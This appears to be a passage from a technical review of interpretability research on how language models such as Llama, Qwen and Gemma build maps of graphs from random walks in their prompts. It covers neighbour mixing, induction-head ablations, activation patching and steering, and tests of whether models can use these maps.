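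On other graphs, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian take the place of the waves. The Laplacian is $L=D-A$, where $A$ records which nodes are neighbours and $D$ has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe how to draw a graph automatically by using the entries of the eigenvectors for the two smallest non-zero eigenvalues as each node's horizontal and vertical positions. The method leaves out the constant eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is zero, because it would give every node the same position. The smallest eigenvalues belong to the smoothest patterns, so neighbour mixing favours much the same patterns as the drawing method. On the four-by-four grid, where nodes have different numbers of neighbours, one round of mixing raises the share of the first two components from about 13% to 37%.

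The calculation also gives the map's position in the model's vector space. If $z_i$ is the value of a smooth pattern at node $i$, the matching direction is roughly $\sum_i z_i e_i$, a weighted sum of the words' own vectors. Moving the same words to other cells changes the weights and therefore the direction. This explains why the planes barely aligned when only the positions of the words changed, a result that surprised Ransome.

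### The word's own vector is essential

If a model replaced each vector with its neighbours' average instead of adding the average to it, each wave's variance on the ten-node ring would be multiplied by $\cos^2(2\pi k/10)$. The alternating wave would keep all its variance, and the ring waves would keep 65%, the same as the jagged waves with $k=4$. PC1 would split the nodes into two alternating groups, and no ring would appear in the first two components. The same problem affects every graph whose nodes can be coloured black and white so that neighbours always differ, which includes the grid and the honeycomb. The residual stream avoids this problem by carrying each word's own vector forward.

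The added vector must also resemble the neighbour's original vector. Arditi notes that a real attention head multiplies what it copies by a matrix of low rank, at most 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a single head cannot copy the vector unchanged. If the matrix turned the neighbour's vector into something unrelated to the original, the variance of wave $k$ would be proportional to $1+s\cos^2(2\pi k/10)$ for some strength $s$, and the alternating wave would again have the largest variance. If the words' vectors were random, even a head that copied 128 directions perfectly and dropped the rest would raise the ring's share only from 22% to about 24%. But real word vectors don't differ equally in all directions, and a model has many heads and layers, so mixing can be stronger than this.

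There is direct evidence that the copied content keeps some of its original direction. Arditi took the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk and projected each vector, without averaging, onto the plane of the map. The vectors for "math" clustered by the preceding word. When "math" followed "plane", its vector tended to lie between the averages for the two words, and when it followed "egg", between the averages for "egg" and "math".

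### Mixing and energy minimisation

Park and colleagues support their own explanation, energy minimisation, with a theorem that an arrangement with low Dirichlet energy would produce the map. Write the word means as the rows of a matrix $H$, and decompose it into patterns $u_k$ with singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much of each pattern $H$ contains. The energy is then

$$E(H)=\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,E(u_k).$$

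To rule out the trivial solution of identical vectors, the theorem sets a lower bound on each of the first $s$ singular values, $\sigma_k\ge\epsilon_k$ with $\epsilon_1>\epsilon_2>\dots>\epsilon_s>0$. At the minimum energy, each of these singular values equals its lower bound, and the patterns with the least energy have the largest singular values. The constant pattern comes first, but PCA removes it, so PC1 and PC2 are the next two patterns, which the drawing method also uses.

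The theorem shows that minimisation would produce the map, but the map could have other causes. The floors also determine in advance how much variance each direction keeps, so the theorem can't explain why two directions dominate.

On a ring, mixing and energy minimisation are almost the same operation. The average of a node's two neighbours is $e_i-\tfrac12(Le)_i$, so a mixing round gives

$$\tilde e_i=2\left(e_i-\tfrac14 (Le)_i\right).$$

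Since $Le$ is proportional to the gradient of the energy, each round takes one step of gradient descent and then doubles all the vectors. We would therefore expect the close match that Park and colleagues found between the principal components and the drawing coordinates under either account.

The doubling does affect the energy. On the ten-node ring, the first round halves the energy, but the second raises it by 75% because the vectors have grown. The ring's share of the variance rises both times, from 22% to 60% and then to 77%. The map can therefore become clearer while the raw energy increases, so the raw energy is unlikely to be what drives the process. The energy divided by the total variance falls in both rounds.

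The same patterns can arise without a prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) analyses a simplified model that memorises a graph in its weights by gradient descent. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's embeddings converge to the same smooth eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Finding such a pattern is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

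### From one round to a deep transformer

Yang and colleagues extend neighbour mixing to a network with many layers and a growing context. They assume a form for attention rather than deriving it, and prove what would follow in a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no residual connections.

The assumed attention in each layer is a blend of four kinds: attention to earlier occurrences of the current word (weight $\rho_A$), to occurrences of that word's neighbours ($\rho_B$), to all words ($\rho_O$), and to the first token of the prompt ($\rho_T$). The first three kinds must not concentrate on the early part of the text, and each must be spread over its eligible words roughly in proportion to how often those words have occurred.

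The first result is that, at position $k$, the vector of an occurrence of word $x$ lies within $\gamma/\sqrt k$ of a fixed vector $z_x$, which depends only on the word. As the text grows, the vectors for "bird" approach the same point, because attention averages over more earlier words, so chance differences in what the walk has visited matter less.

The second result concerns depth. Once the vectors have settled, a layer's attention changes them as follows:

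$$z'_x=\rho_A z_x+\rho_B\sum_{y\in\mathcal N(x)}\frac{\pi_y}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal N(x)}\pi_{y'}}\,z_y+\text{a term common to all words},$$

where $\pi_y$ is the long-run frequency of word $y$. PCA removes the common term, which contains everything that comes from the first token and from attention to all words. What remains is the toy model with adjustable weights. A pattern that neighbour averaging multiplies by $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\rho_A+\rho_B\lambda$ in each layer, so the smooth patterns gain on the rough ones at every step. Yang and colleagues prove that the ratio of rough to smooth tends to zero as first the context and then the number of layers goes to infinity. They call the process "double convergence".

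The feed-forward networks between attention layers could undo this smoothing. The proof assumes that they amplify the rough patterns, relative to the smooth ones, by less than attention suppresses them. An appendix adds residual connections, which increase the self-weight by 1. This slows convergence because each layer then changes the vectors proportionally less.

### Energy, distortion and noise

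Park and colleagues found that the energy falls as the context grows but never reaches zero. Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the energy among the patterns. Rough patterns have the most energy for a given variance, so the total energy falls as they fade. The smooth patterns remain and keep it above zero. When Yang and colleagues rescaled Llama's word means to the same total size at every layer, the total energy fell with depth and the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose, as their explanation predicts.

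Averaging explains the map well in a network of moderate depth, but with enough layers, averaging alone would also destroy it. With $\rho_A=\rho_B=\tfrac12$ and no residual connections, attention multiplies the smoothest waves on the ten-node ring by 0.90 in every layer, so after 32 layers they would have less than 0.2% of their original variance. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about the ratio of rough to smooth. Something else in the model, such as the residual connections or the feed-forward networks, must keep the smooth waves from fading.

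The theory also offers a reason for the map's uneven spacing, which Park and colleagues had attributed to the walk's more frequent visits to the central words. Yang and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is the frequency weighting in attention. This weighting in effect gives the link between $x$ and $y$ a strength of $\pi_x\pi_y$, so central links count for more.

The arithmetic for the four-by-four grid suggests that the wide centre needs neither explanation. When every link counts equally, the smoothest pattern puts the four columns at −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the middle gap is already 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. When the links are weighted by frequency, the theory implies word-vector positions with a ratio between 1.3 and 1.4. One round of toy mixing gives about 2. The weighting does add a slight bulge, because the corner words move inwards relative to the other edge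 words.

A third prediction is that in-context learning tolerates noise. Yang and colleagues tested this by letting the walk jump to a random word with 1% probability at each step, then counting transitions between non-neighbours in a sliding window of 500 tokens. The count stayed roughly constant in the input but fell in the model's output until practically every transition was valid.

Neighbour mixing explains why random jumps would leave the map intact. A jump is equally likely to start from any occurrence and to land on any word, so over many jumps the noise adds the same average vector to every word, which PCA subtracts. But passing this test is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that only counted which word followed which would also pass. After 1,000 tokens on the grid, a typical word has been followed by each of its neighbours about 20 times and by any given non-neighbour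 less than once.

### How well do the assumptions fit?

Yang and colleagues checked the assumed form of attention in Llama and found that over 72% of attention goes to the same word, to neighbouring words or to the first token. They left out the fourth kind, attention to all words, because it would have included everything.

That figure is limited support for the theory. It counts the first token, which often receives a large share of attention but contributes nothing to the map. It should also be compared with a baseline, because on the four-by-four grid, attention spread evenly over the whole context would already place about 28% of its weight on the same word or its neighbours. Finally, the figure measures only where attention goes. The proof also requires attention to be divided among the neighbours in proportion to their frequency, which a head that attends only to the previous word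 does not do.

The mixing in Llama is clearly far from the theory's limit. On a 16-word ring, the toy model gives a normalised energy of 0.40 after one full round of mixing. Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured 0.83 at layer 26 of Llama. The toy model reaches 0.83 if each word adds only about a quarter of its neighbours' average. The ring waves would then still have the largest expected variance of any pattern, but they would hold only about 21% of the total. Noise in the word means also raises the energy, so the actual mixing may be stronger than this estimate. If each of 26 layers added just a tenth of the neighbours' average, the toy model's energy would fall to about 0.16.

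Kowalyshyn and colleagues also see a problem for local accounts in their mixed prompts, where a grid and a ring over the same words appeared in separate components. They argue that a model that accumulated local transitions would blend the two graphs into one representation. But ordinary mixing can also leave traces of both graphs in the leading directions. In a half-and-half mixture, each word receives half of its grid neighbours' average and half of its ring neighbours' average. A pattern that is smooth on one graph and unrelated to the other still gets half the usual boost, which about doubles its variance. The components are perpendicular, but this is not evidence against mixing, since PCA always makes them so. With only 16 words, though, the grid and ring patterns would usually overlap, and PCA might well blend them. A cleaner separation than mixing predicts would count against mixing,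 but showing this requires a simulation with the same word placements.

### Why does the map take so long to appear?

The toy model's most serious difficulty is timing. Heads that attend to the previous word work from the start of the text, but Llama's grid becomes clear only after hundreds of tokens. Arditi acknowledges this as an open problem.

Sparse data cannot explain the delay. The averaging window is 50 tokens long at both 200 and 1,400 tokens, so each word mean contains about the same number of occurrences, preceded by about the same number of neighbours. Ransome used the last four occurrences of each word, which fixes the sample size exactly. If mixing with the previous word were the only cause, the map should be about as clear at 200 tokens as at 1,400.

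Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may give a more complete account. Their theory gives a reason for improvement with context, because the bound on a vector's distance from its settled position shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. Between 200 and 1,400 tokens, the bound falls by a factor of about 2.6, even if the averaging window stays the same.

But this gain depends on heads that spread their attention over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours. A head that attends only to the previous position averages nothing, however long the text. As a result, in Arditi's plot of individual vectors, the occurrences of "math" still form separate clusters by preceding word near the end of a 1,400-word walk. The theory requires them to have converged to one point.

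The size of the delay is also hard to explain. After 200 tokens on the grid, a word's neighbours have together appeared about 25 to 60 times. Attention spread over that many occurrences would already give a fairly accurate average, so a theory based on sampling error would predict a recognisable map by then. The bound does not predict when a map should become visible, because it is only an upper limit and its constants can grow from layer to layer. Because the bound only tightens with more context, it also does not explain the cases in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* where the arrangement formed early and then deteriorated.

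The theory therefore resolves only part of the difficulty, and it replaces the toy model's mechanism with another to do so. It also holds the weight on neighbours, $\rho_B$, constant throughout the text. In a real model, a head can attend to a word's neighbours elsewhere in the prompt only after the prompt has linked them to that word. If $\rho_B$ grows as those links accumulate, the map would emerge gradually even with a fixed averaging window. Yang and colleagues assume the attention pattern from the start, so their theory leaves out the stage at which the model would learn which words are neighbours.

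## Is copying by attention heads enough to explain the map?

Neighbour mixing can arrange the words like the graph, but it does not explain how the model chooses a valid next word. Arditi proposes that an induction circuit does this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. If the circuit is enough, the model can solve the task without using the map.

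### How an induction circuit continues a walk

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced in-context learning partly to these circuits, which consist of two kinds of attention head in different layers. Suppose the walk so far is "apple, bird, milk, house, apple", once around a square of four cells. At the second position, a previous-token head attends to the first position and adds information to the vector for "bird" that marks "apple" as the previous word.

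The word at the fifth position is "apple" again. An induction head in a later layer forms a query from "apple" and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. The second position matches best because its tag is "apple". The head copies "bird" from that position into the vector at the fifth position, which makes the model more likely to predict "bird" next. The process needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "bird" and the second "apple" share no information at the start.

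"Bird" is a valid answer because the walk has already moved from "apple" to "bird", and it only moves between neighbours. If the walk later goes from "apple" to "house", the head can attend to both and give some probability to each. The four-by-four grid has only 48 possible steps, counting both directions, and a long walk takes each many times. A model that recalls these steps can list every valid move without any information about rows and columns.

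In Arditi's account, the map is a side effect of the tagging step that copying requires. Averaged over many occurrences of a word, the tags amount to neighbour mixing. They would also explain why the vector for a single occurrence tends to lie between the averages for the current word and the previous one.

### What happens when the heads are removed

To find induction heads and previous-token heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi used a text of 32 random tokens repeated once. In the second half, an induction head attends 31 positions back, to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. A previous-token head attends one position back throughout the text. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how much attention they gave to these positions, set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, and measured accuracy on 16 grid walks.

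| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing about 3% of the heads thus eliminates most of the model's advantage over uniform guessing, which would score about 0.2. The random heads came from outside both top-32 lists, so the damage is not simply due to losing any 32 heads. But they are an imperfect control because they may matter less than the top-ranked heads whatever the task. Heads with equally large outputs would make a fairer comparison.

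The ablations leave some of the model's performance unexplained. Without the 32 induction heads, accuracy still rises as the walk gets longer, whereas without the 32 previous-token heads it levels off. Lower-ranked induction heads or a different mechanism could account for the continued rise. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar result with another kind of sequence. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, but a model with 3 billion stayed above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, notes that the two-part circuit is sufficient in a small two-layer model but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

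The grid is still visible in the first two components after removing 32 induction heads, but not after removing 32 previous-token heads. Accuracy without the induction heads was only 0.40, so a visible map isn't enough for accurate predictions. The map could still be useful, because induction heads may be the components that use it. Removing previous-token heads can't settle whether it is, since that removes both the map and the tags that induction heads need.

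Induction heads could also contribute to the map, because they too add a neighbour's content to the current word's vector. Yang and colleagues present the attention in their theory as a generalisation of induction heads. But the map survives in Llama without the 32 strongest induction heads, so the previous-token heads are probably its main source there. Because Arditi judged the map from plots, the removal may still have weakened it without making it unrecognisable.

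When Ransome removed the top 32 previous-token heads, the model gave 28% of its probability to valid neighbours. When Ransome also deleted the map's three-dimensional subspace, this fell to 20%, where chance is 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model, rather than a by-product.

The drop is hard to interpret. Deleting the subspace lowers accuracy by 20 of the 71 percentage points above chance in the intact model, and by 8 of the remaining 9 once the heads are removed. The map's directions clearly contain useful information, but deleting them also damages the tags and queries that an induction circuit has to match, so accuracy should fall even if the model is only copying. Ransome also found that the model learned to predict neighbours on several new graphs, but this doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because copying works on any graph.

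### Copying can be gradual

The comparison by Park and colleagues ruled out only copying with perfect recall, and real induction heads need not recall perfectly. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences where each token depends on the previous few, and found that the models smooth their n-gram counts. A marker at the start of the text can act as a fixed number of imaginary observations spread evenly over the vocabulary, which dominate the prediction when there are few real observations.

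For a walk, suppose the current word has occurred $n$ times before and the marker counts as $a$ observations. The vocabulary is so large that almost none of the imaginary observations fall on a valid neighbour. The probability on valid neighbours is then about

$$\frac{n}{n+a}=\sigma(\ln n-\ln a),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

On a 16-word graph, $n$ is about a sixteenth of the context length. If $a=7$, accuracy is about 0.19 after 26 tokens, 0.64 after 200 and 0.90 after 1,000. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of context length, rising slowly at first and then faster, much like the two phases that Park and colleagues describe.

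The value 7 was chosen here to match Llama's accuracy at 1,000 tokens, so only the shape of the curve is informative. No one has shown that Llama's induction heads smooth by this amount. Still, a gradual rise in accuracy does not rule out copying.

D'Angelo and colleagues also describe a second kind of smoothing, in which a head gives some weight to positions that match only partly or not at all. On a walk, this would keep accuracy below 1 no matter how long the prompt was, because some attention would always go to words that had followed a word other than the current one.

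### Does Llama prefer the simpler graph?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying is only part of the explanation, and that Llama-3.1-8B also infers which graph produced the text. They built prompts from 100-token segments, each a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a 16-word ring, and varied the share of ring segments. The two graphs used different words in one version and the same 16 words in another.

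To analyse accuracy, they adapted a formula from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Bigelow and colleagues treat a model as if it had a degree of belief in a hypothesis, which grows as evidence accumulates in the prompt. For graph $k$ and a context of $N$ tokens, the adapted formula is

$$\hat p_k(N)=p_{0,k}+(q_k-p_{0,k})\,\sigma\!\left(b_k+\gamma_kN^{1-\alpha_k}\right).$$

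Accuracy starts at $p_{0,k}$ and approaches $q_k$. A negative $b_k$ represents initial scepticism, $\gamma_k$ the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha_k$ the declining value of further evidence. Bigelow and colleagues tested their version mainly on prompts that lead a model to answer questions as a particular persona would. Its predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average. The "dual nature" in their title refers to prompting and steering (adding a vector to the model's activations). Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite the work as evidence that Bayesian updating and induction circuits both contribute, but Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model carries out the updating.

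Kowalyshyn and colleagues add a penalty for complexity, which they measure as the number of bits needed to list a graph's links. That is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring:

$$b_{\text{grid}}=b_0-96\lambda,\qquad b_{\text{ring}}=b_0-64\lambda .$$

The fitted $\lambda$ was positive in both versions of the experiment. The researchers interpret this as a preference for simpler graphs, which pure copying should not produce.

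With just two graphs, however, a positive $\lambda$ means only that $b_{\text{grid}}$ is lower than $b_{\text{ring}}$. The graphs differ in many ways besides complexity, and some of these differences make the ring easier for a copier. Each possible step occurs once in 32 moves on the ring but once in 48 on the grid, so confidence in individual pairs can build up faster on the ring. A walk also returns to the same word after two steps half the time on the ring but a third of the time on the grid. Early in the prompt, the current word is therefore more likely to have a recorded successor on the ring.

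The fit for shared words also has a problem, because the optimiser pushed $b_0$ to its lowest permitted value, −15. Kowalyshyn and colleagues warn that this may bias $\lambda$ towards zero, but it can also bias it upwards. Suppose the best value of $b$ were −20 for both graphs, which would mean no preference. Since $b_0$ cannot go below −15, the fit can approach −20 only by making $\lambda$ positive. A $\lambda$ of 0.06, for example, gives −20.8 for the grid and −18.8 for the ring. Copying could also produce a very negative $b$, because the smoothed counting curve is a limiting case of the belief formula, with $\alpha$ approaching 1 and $b$ falling without limit.

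Accuracy on the grid also began to rise sharply later when more of the prompt came from the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe this as competition between hypotheses, but copying could also explain the delay. If half of the segments come from the ring, the prompt must be about twice as long to contain the same number of grid steps. If the grid and ring share words, a copier will also retrieve ring neighbours.

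### Two graphs in the same set of vectors

When the two graphs used the same words and each supplied half of the prompt, the word means represented both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against a circuit that only records local transitions. But mixing with the average of the two neighbour matrices also favours the smooth patterns of both graphs. If the graphs' layouts are unrelated, about the first four components should contain much of both maps.

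Random placement also makes the two maps nearly perpendicular. Sixteen centred points span 15 dimensions, and on average only 2/15 (13%) of the squared length of a vector in one randomly chosen plane lies in another. Near-perpendicular maps are therefore not evidence that the model has inferred two separate graphs.

If the separation were cleaner than mixing predicts, that would be evidence of something more than mixing, but the published plots don't establish this. They show the same projection twice, once with the grid's links drawn on it and once with the ring's. As a next step, Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose measuring the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' smooth patterns.

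Kowalyshyn and colleagues' energy measurements also don't support the claim that the geometry came to match the graph. They write that the geometry and the improvement in accuracy "move together", but the normalised energy on the ring did not measurably fall as the prompt grew.

### Transferring the preference for one graph

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also changed the activations directly through activation patching, which means inserting a vector saved from one run of the model into another run. One prompt was a grid walk and the other a ring walk, both 1,400 tokens long and ending on the same word. They replaced the last word's residual vector in the ring run with the corresponding vector from the grid run, then compared the average score of the word's grid neighbours with that of its ring neighbours. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the ring run showed the grid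 run's full preference.

They made a separate comparison for grid neighbours that were never linked to the final word in the ring prompt. A positive contrast in the last column favours the grid.

| Patched after layer | Effect | Contrast for links absent from the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the last column as evidence against simple replay of observed transitions. But the vector came from a grid prompt, which did contain these links. A 1,400-token walk crosses each one about 58 times on average. By the later layers, an induction circuit in the grid run would already have copied the valid neighbours into the last word's vector, so moving that vector to the ring run would also transfer the answer.

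The nearly complete effect at layer 30 is unsurprising for the same reason. A patch after the last layer would always have an effect of 1, because the model computes its prediction from the last word's vector alone. The weaker effect at layer 16 also fits with copying, since later layers can still retrieve ring neighbours from the prompt. Patching shows that the preference is present in the last word's vector and roughly at which layer it appears, but not whether the model copied it or inferred it from a map.

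In the steering experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used one vector for many prompts. They computed it by averaging the last word's vector over 1,000 grid prompts and subtracting the average over 1,000 ring prompts. They then added multiples of this difference to the last word's vector at layers 20 to 28 in new ring prompts. Adding five times the difference recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the graphs, and subtracting the same amount moved the contrast by 0.192 in the opposite direction. A random vector of equal length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed after shuffling the graph labels recovered −0.006.

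The controls make it unlikely that any large disturbance would have the same effect, so a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt influences the predictions. It is less clear whether that direction represents the graph as a whole. A grid walk visits central words more often than corner words, while a ring walk visits all words equally. If the words keep their places from prompt to prompt, averaging what a copier retrieves gives a vector that favours the central words. Adding this vector would tend to help the grid, because the neighbours of a grid word are slightly more central than average. This may be too weak to explain the whole effect, but the label-shuffling control can't rule it out, because shuffling also removes the frequency differences. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that steering had much less effect on links absent from the prompt, where knowledge of the whole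 graph should have helped most.

### Links that the prompt never contains

A better test is to leave a link out of the whole prompt, so that there is no occurrence of it to copy. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* does this with a two-level task. Each cell of a four-by-four grid stands for a group of four similar words, such as animals or foods. A walk moves between cells, and the prompt shows only a randomly chosen word for each cell it visits. For some neighbouring cells, certain word pairs never appear consecutively in the prompt, but Gemma-2-27B still predicts these transitions.

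This result is evidence that the model generalises rather than only recalling exact pairs, but an induction circuit with approximate matching might do the same without a map of the grid. If "dog" has been followed by "bread" but "cat" has not, a query from "cat" may partly match the tag for "dog", because the two words already have similar vectors. The head would then retrieve "bread".

A second test in the same paper, on a six-by-six grid with one word per cell, is less informative. It inserts a five-word walk once near the start of the prompt and checks whether this improves predictions when the walk appears again near the end. The insertion made very little difference, and the paper infers that the model does not rely solely on copying. But an induction circuit needs only pairs of consecutive words, and each of the 120 possible steps occurs about 8.5 times on average in 1,024 tokens, so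 one extra occurrence should hardly change the predictions even if the model only copies.

A stricter experiment would combine the two designs by assigning unrelated words to the cells, one per cell, and using a walk that never crosses a chosen link. The words on either side of that link would still be close together on the map, because other short paths connect them. After one of these words, a model that used the map should give the other a higher probability than an equally frequent distant word, whereas exact copying would not favour it.

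## Can a model use the map for a new task?

A model that predicts a link the walk never crossed is still naming a neighbour, which is the task that produced the map. Someone who knows a city's layout can also say what lies two blocks east of the station. Researchers have tested whether language models can do something similar with words whose layout they have only just encountered in a prompt.

The map can be readable, causal, or usable. It is readable if an observer can recover the graph from the activations, for example with PCA or a trained probe. It is causal if changing it changes the model's prediction of the next word. Park and colleagues tested this by substituting word vectors, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested it by patching and steering between graphs. The map is usable if the model can draw on it to answer questions other than which word comes next in the walk. A readable map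 may not be causal, since later layers may not depend on it. A causal map may still not be usable, because the components that continue a walk may play no part in answering other questions.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it does not. A "flexibly deployable" representation is also deployable in contexts other than the one that created it.

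### Models that have a map but answer badly

Lepori and colleagues tested the four instruction-tuned Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 models in which they had reproduced the map. The first part of each prompt arranges the words, through a walk on a grid or a list of neighbouring pairs from a line. The second part asks for something that depends on the arrangement. For each model and graph, the researchers chose the context length at which distances between the word means best matched distances on the graph, so that a wrong answer would be hard to blame on a missing map. These lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600.

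Their first task is ordinary next-word prediction with a short delay. In one version, the model's reply begins with the walk, so the next word follows immediately. In the other, the walk is in the user's message, and the model has to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. Over 1,000 word placements per condition, the models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second. The geometry was about equally good in both, and if anything slightly better in the second. Extending the context to 1,500 did not help.

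This shows that a clear map is not enough for accurate predictions, as Arditi's removal of induction heads also suggested. But the map may not be what fails after a delay. An induction head uses the current word to form its query, and after the formatting tokens the model predicts from a position that no longer holds that word. It must retrieve the word before it can look up what followed it. A model that relied entirely on copying would have the same difficulty.

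The second task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, better tests whether the model can use the map. After the walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "move two cells down". The model must then give the partner of a new word. The prompt usually includes ten example pairs, but it includes only six for the two-step rule on a four-by-four grid, because that grid has only eight valid pairs.

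All four models did poorly. Their best results were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid, with both one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues compare accuracy with a strategy of guessing any word that appeared next to the query word in the walk:

| Graph | Accuracy of guessing a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 | 52.1% |
| Four-by-four grid | 33.3% |
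| Five-by-five grid | 31.2% |

They give no such baseline for the two-step rule, but it is easy to calculate for the four-by-four grid. The rule takes words from the top two rows to the bottom two, so no word appears in more than one pair. Six pairs and the query use up 13 of the 16 words. A model that picked any unused word would therefore be right a third of the time without any knowledge of the grid, and a score of 40% is only slightly better. Elimination also helps with the one-step rule, where guessing a neighbour not yet used as an answer would score nearly 60%.

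To check whether the models failed because they could not work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues gave each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the four-by-four grid, so the models can infer the rule when positions are given as text. But written coordinates also make the rule easier to find, so the control does not show that the models could infer it from distances between vectors.

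The process may break down in the example pairs. Lepori and colleagues found that the same words had higher normalised Dirichlet energy there than in the walk, which means that they matched the graph less well. We would expect this from neighbour mixing, because the word before "city" in an example pair is a label or a word two cells away rather than a neighbour. The later mention of "city" will contain little of the graph's arrangement unless other heads copy it from the walk.

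Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are "largely inert". The models' behaviour supports this, but they define "inert" causally and did not intervene on the map. A model could use the map to some extent and still answer wrongly, so it is safer to conclude that these models could not use it well enough to solve the task.

### What a few worked problems change

Matsutani and colleagues gave models the two-step task after worked demonstrations. The rule is to move two cells to the right on one of five kinds of grid. Each demonstration is a complete problem with its own walk, example pairs, query and answer. The grid has the same shape in every problem, but different fruits occupy its nodes, so the model cannot copy an answer from an earlier problem. The walks are only 48 to 80 words long. Matsutani and colleagues left out queries whose answer appeared exactly two positions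 before or after the query word in the walk, because a model could answer them by copying the word at that fixed distance.

The three Qwen3 models attempted 300 problems per graph, with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. Accuracy improved with more demonstrations for every model and graph, with diminishing gains. It also improved when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape from the one in the final problem. Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-12B, Ministral-3-8B and three closed models showed the same trend.

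Much of this improvement depended little on the graph. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, destroying the information about which words are neighbors, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. They were probably using the elimination strategy described above. On the four-by-four grid, a model that learned from the demonstrations never to repeat a word would improve its accuracy from 1 in 16 (6%) to 1 in 3 (33%).

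To measure this, they counted how often the models chose one of the three remaining words, and how often that choice was correct. Both rates rose with more demonstrations. The choice was correct more than one third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three words, so elimination does not explain everything. The gain was modest for Llama-3.2-3B but much larger for the closed models GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations. These closed models also did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled.

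### The same arrangement in different directions

If the demonstrations helped Qwen3 by improving its map, measures of the map should improve along with accuracy. They did not. For their probe, which identifies neighbours by distance in a plane, Matsutani and colleagues report the chance that a neighbouring pair ranks above a non-neighbouring one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, averaged over five training seeds, were:

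| Layer (of 36) | Score, no demonstrations | Score, 16 demonstrations | Trained with none, tested with 16 | Overlap of planes, 0 and 16 | Overlap of planes, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The scores decline only slightly from the first column to the second. Normalised energy was also largely unchanged for all three Qwen3 models and all five graphs. A third check compared the distances between all pairs of words in the same final walk, with and without demonstrations. After scaling for overall size, the distances barely changed, so the nodes kept their relative positions. The differences were small compared with those between two placements of fruits on the same graph.

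The directions in which the model represents them did change. If $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ are the projections onto two probe planes of dimension $r$, their overlap is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Pi\,\Pi')}{r},$$

which is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the last layer it was 0.19 between 0 and 16 demonstrations, but 0.88 between 16 and 32. The high second figure makes it unlikely that the probes simply settle on different planes each time.

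Matsutani and colleagues also found that the average of the word vectors moves in a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe plane, but in 2,560 dimensions almost any direction would be. A shift shared by all words could not have lowered the probe's scores, because the probe uses differences between vectors, and adding the same $c$ to both vectors leaves their difference unchanged, since $(h_u+c)-(h_v+c)=h_u-h_v$. The lower scores of a probe trained without demonstrations must come from a change in how the words differ from one another, such as a rotation of the map into new directions.

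The improvement therefore comes from what the model does with the prompt after it has represented the walk. Elimination is one part of this, and better access to the map may be another. Two observations support better access. With more demonstrations, the words in the example pairs matched the graph better, which partly repairs the weakness Lepori and colleagues found. The position that produces the answer also attended more to the walk and less to the example pairs, mainly in the middle and later layers.

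### Does erasing the map hurt more after demonstrations?

Matsutani and colleagues tested for causal use by erasing the map from the words of the final walk. At each layer, they replaced a word's vector $h$ with

$$h-\Pi\,(h-\bar h),$$

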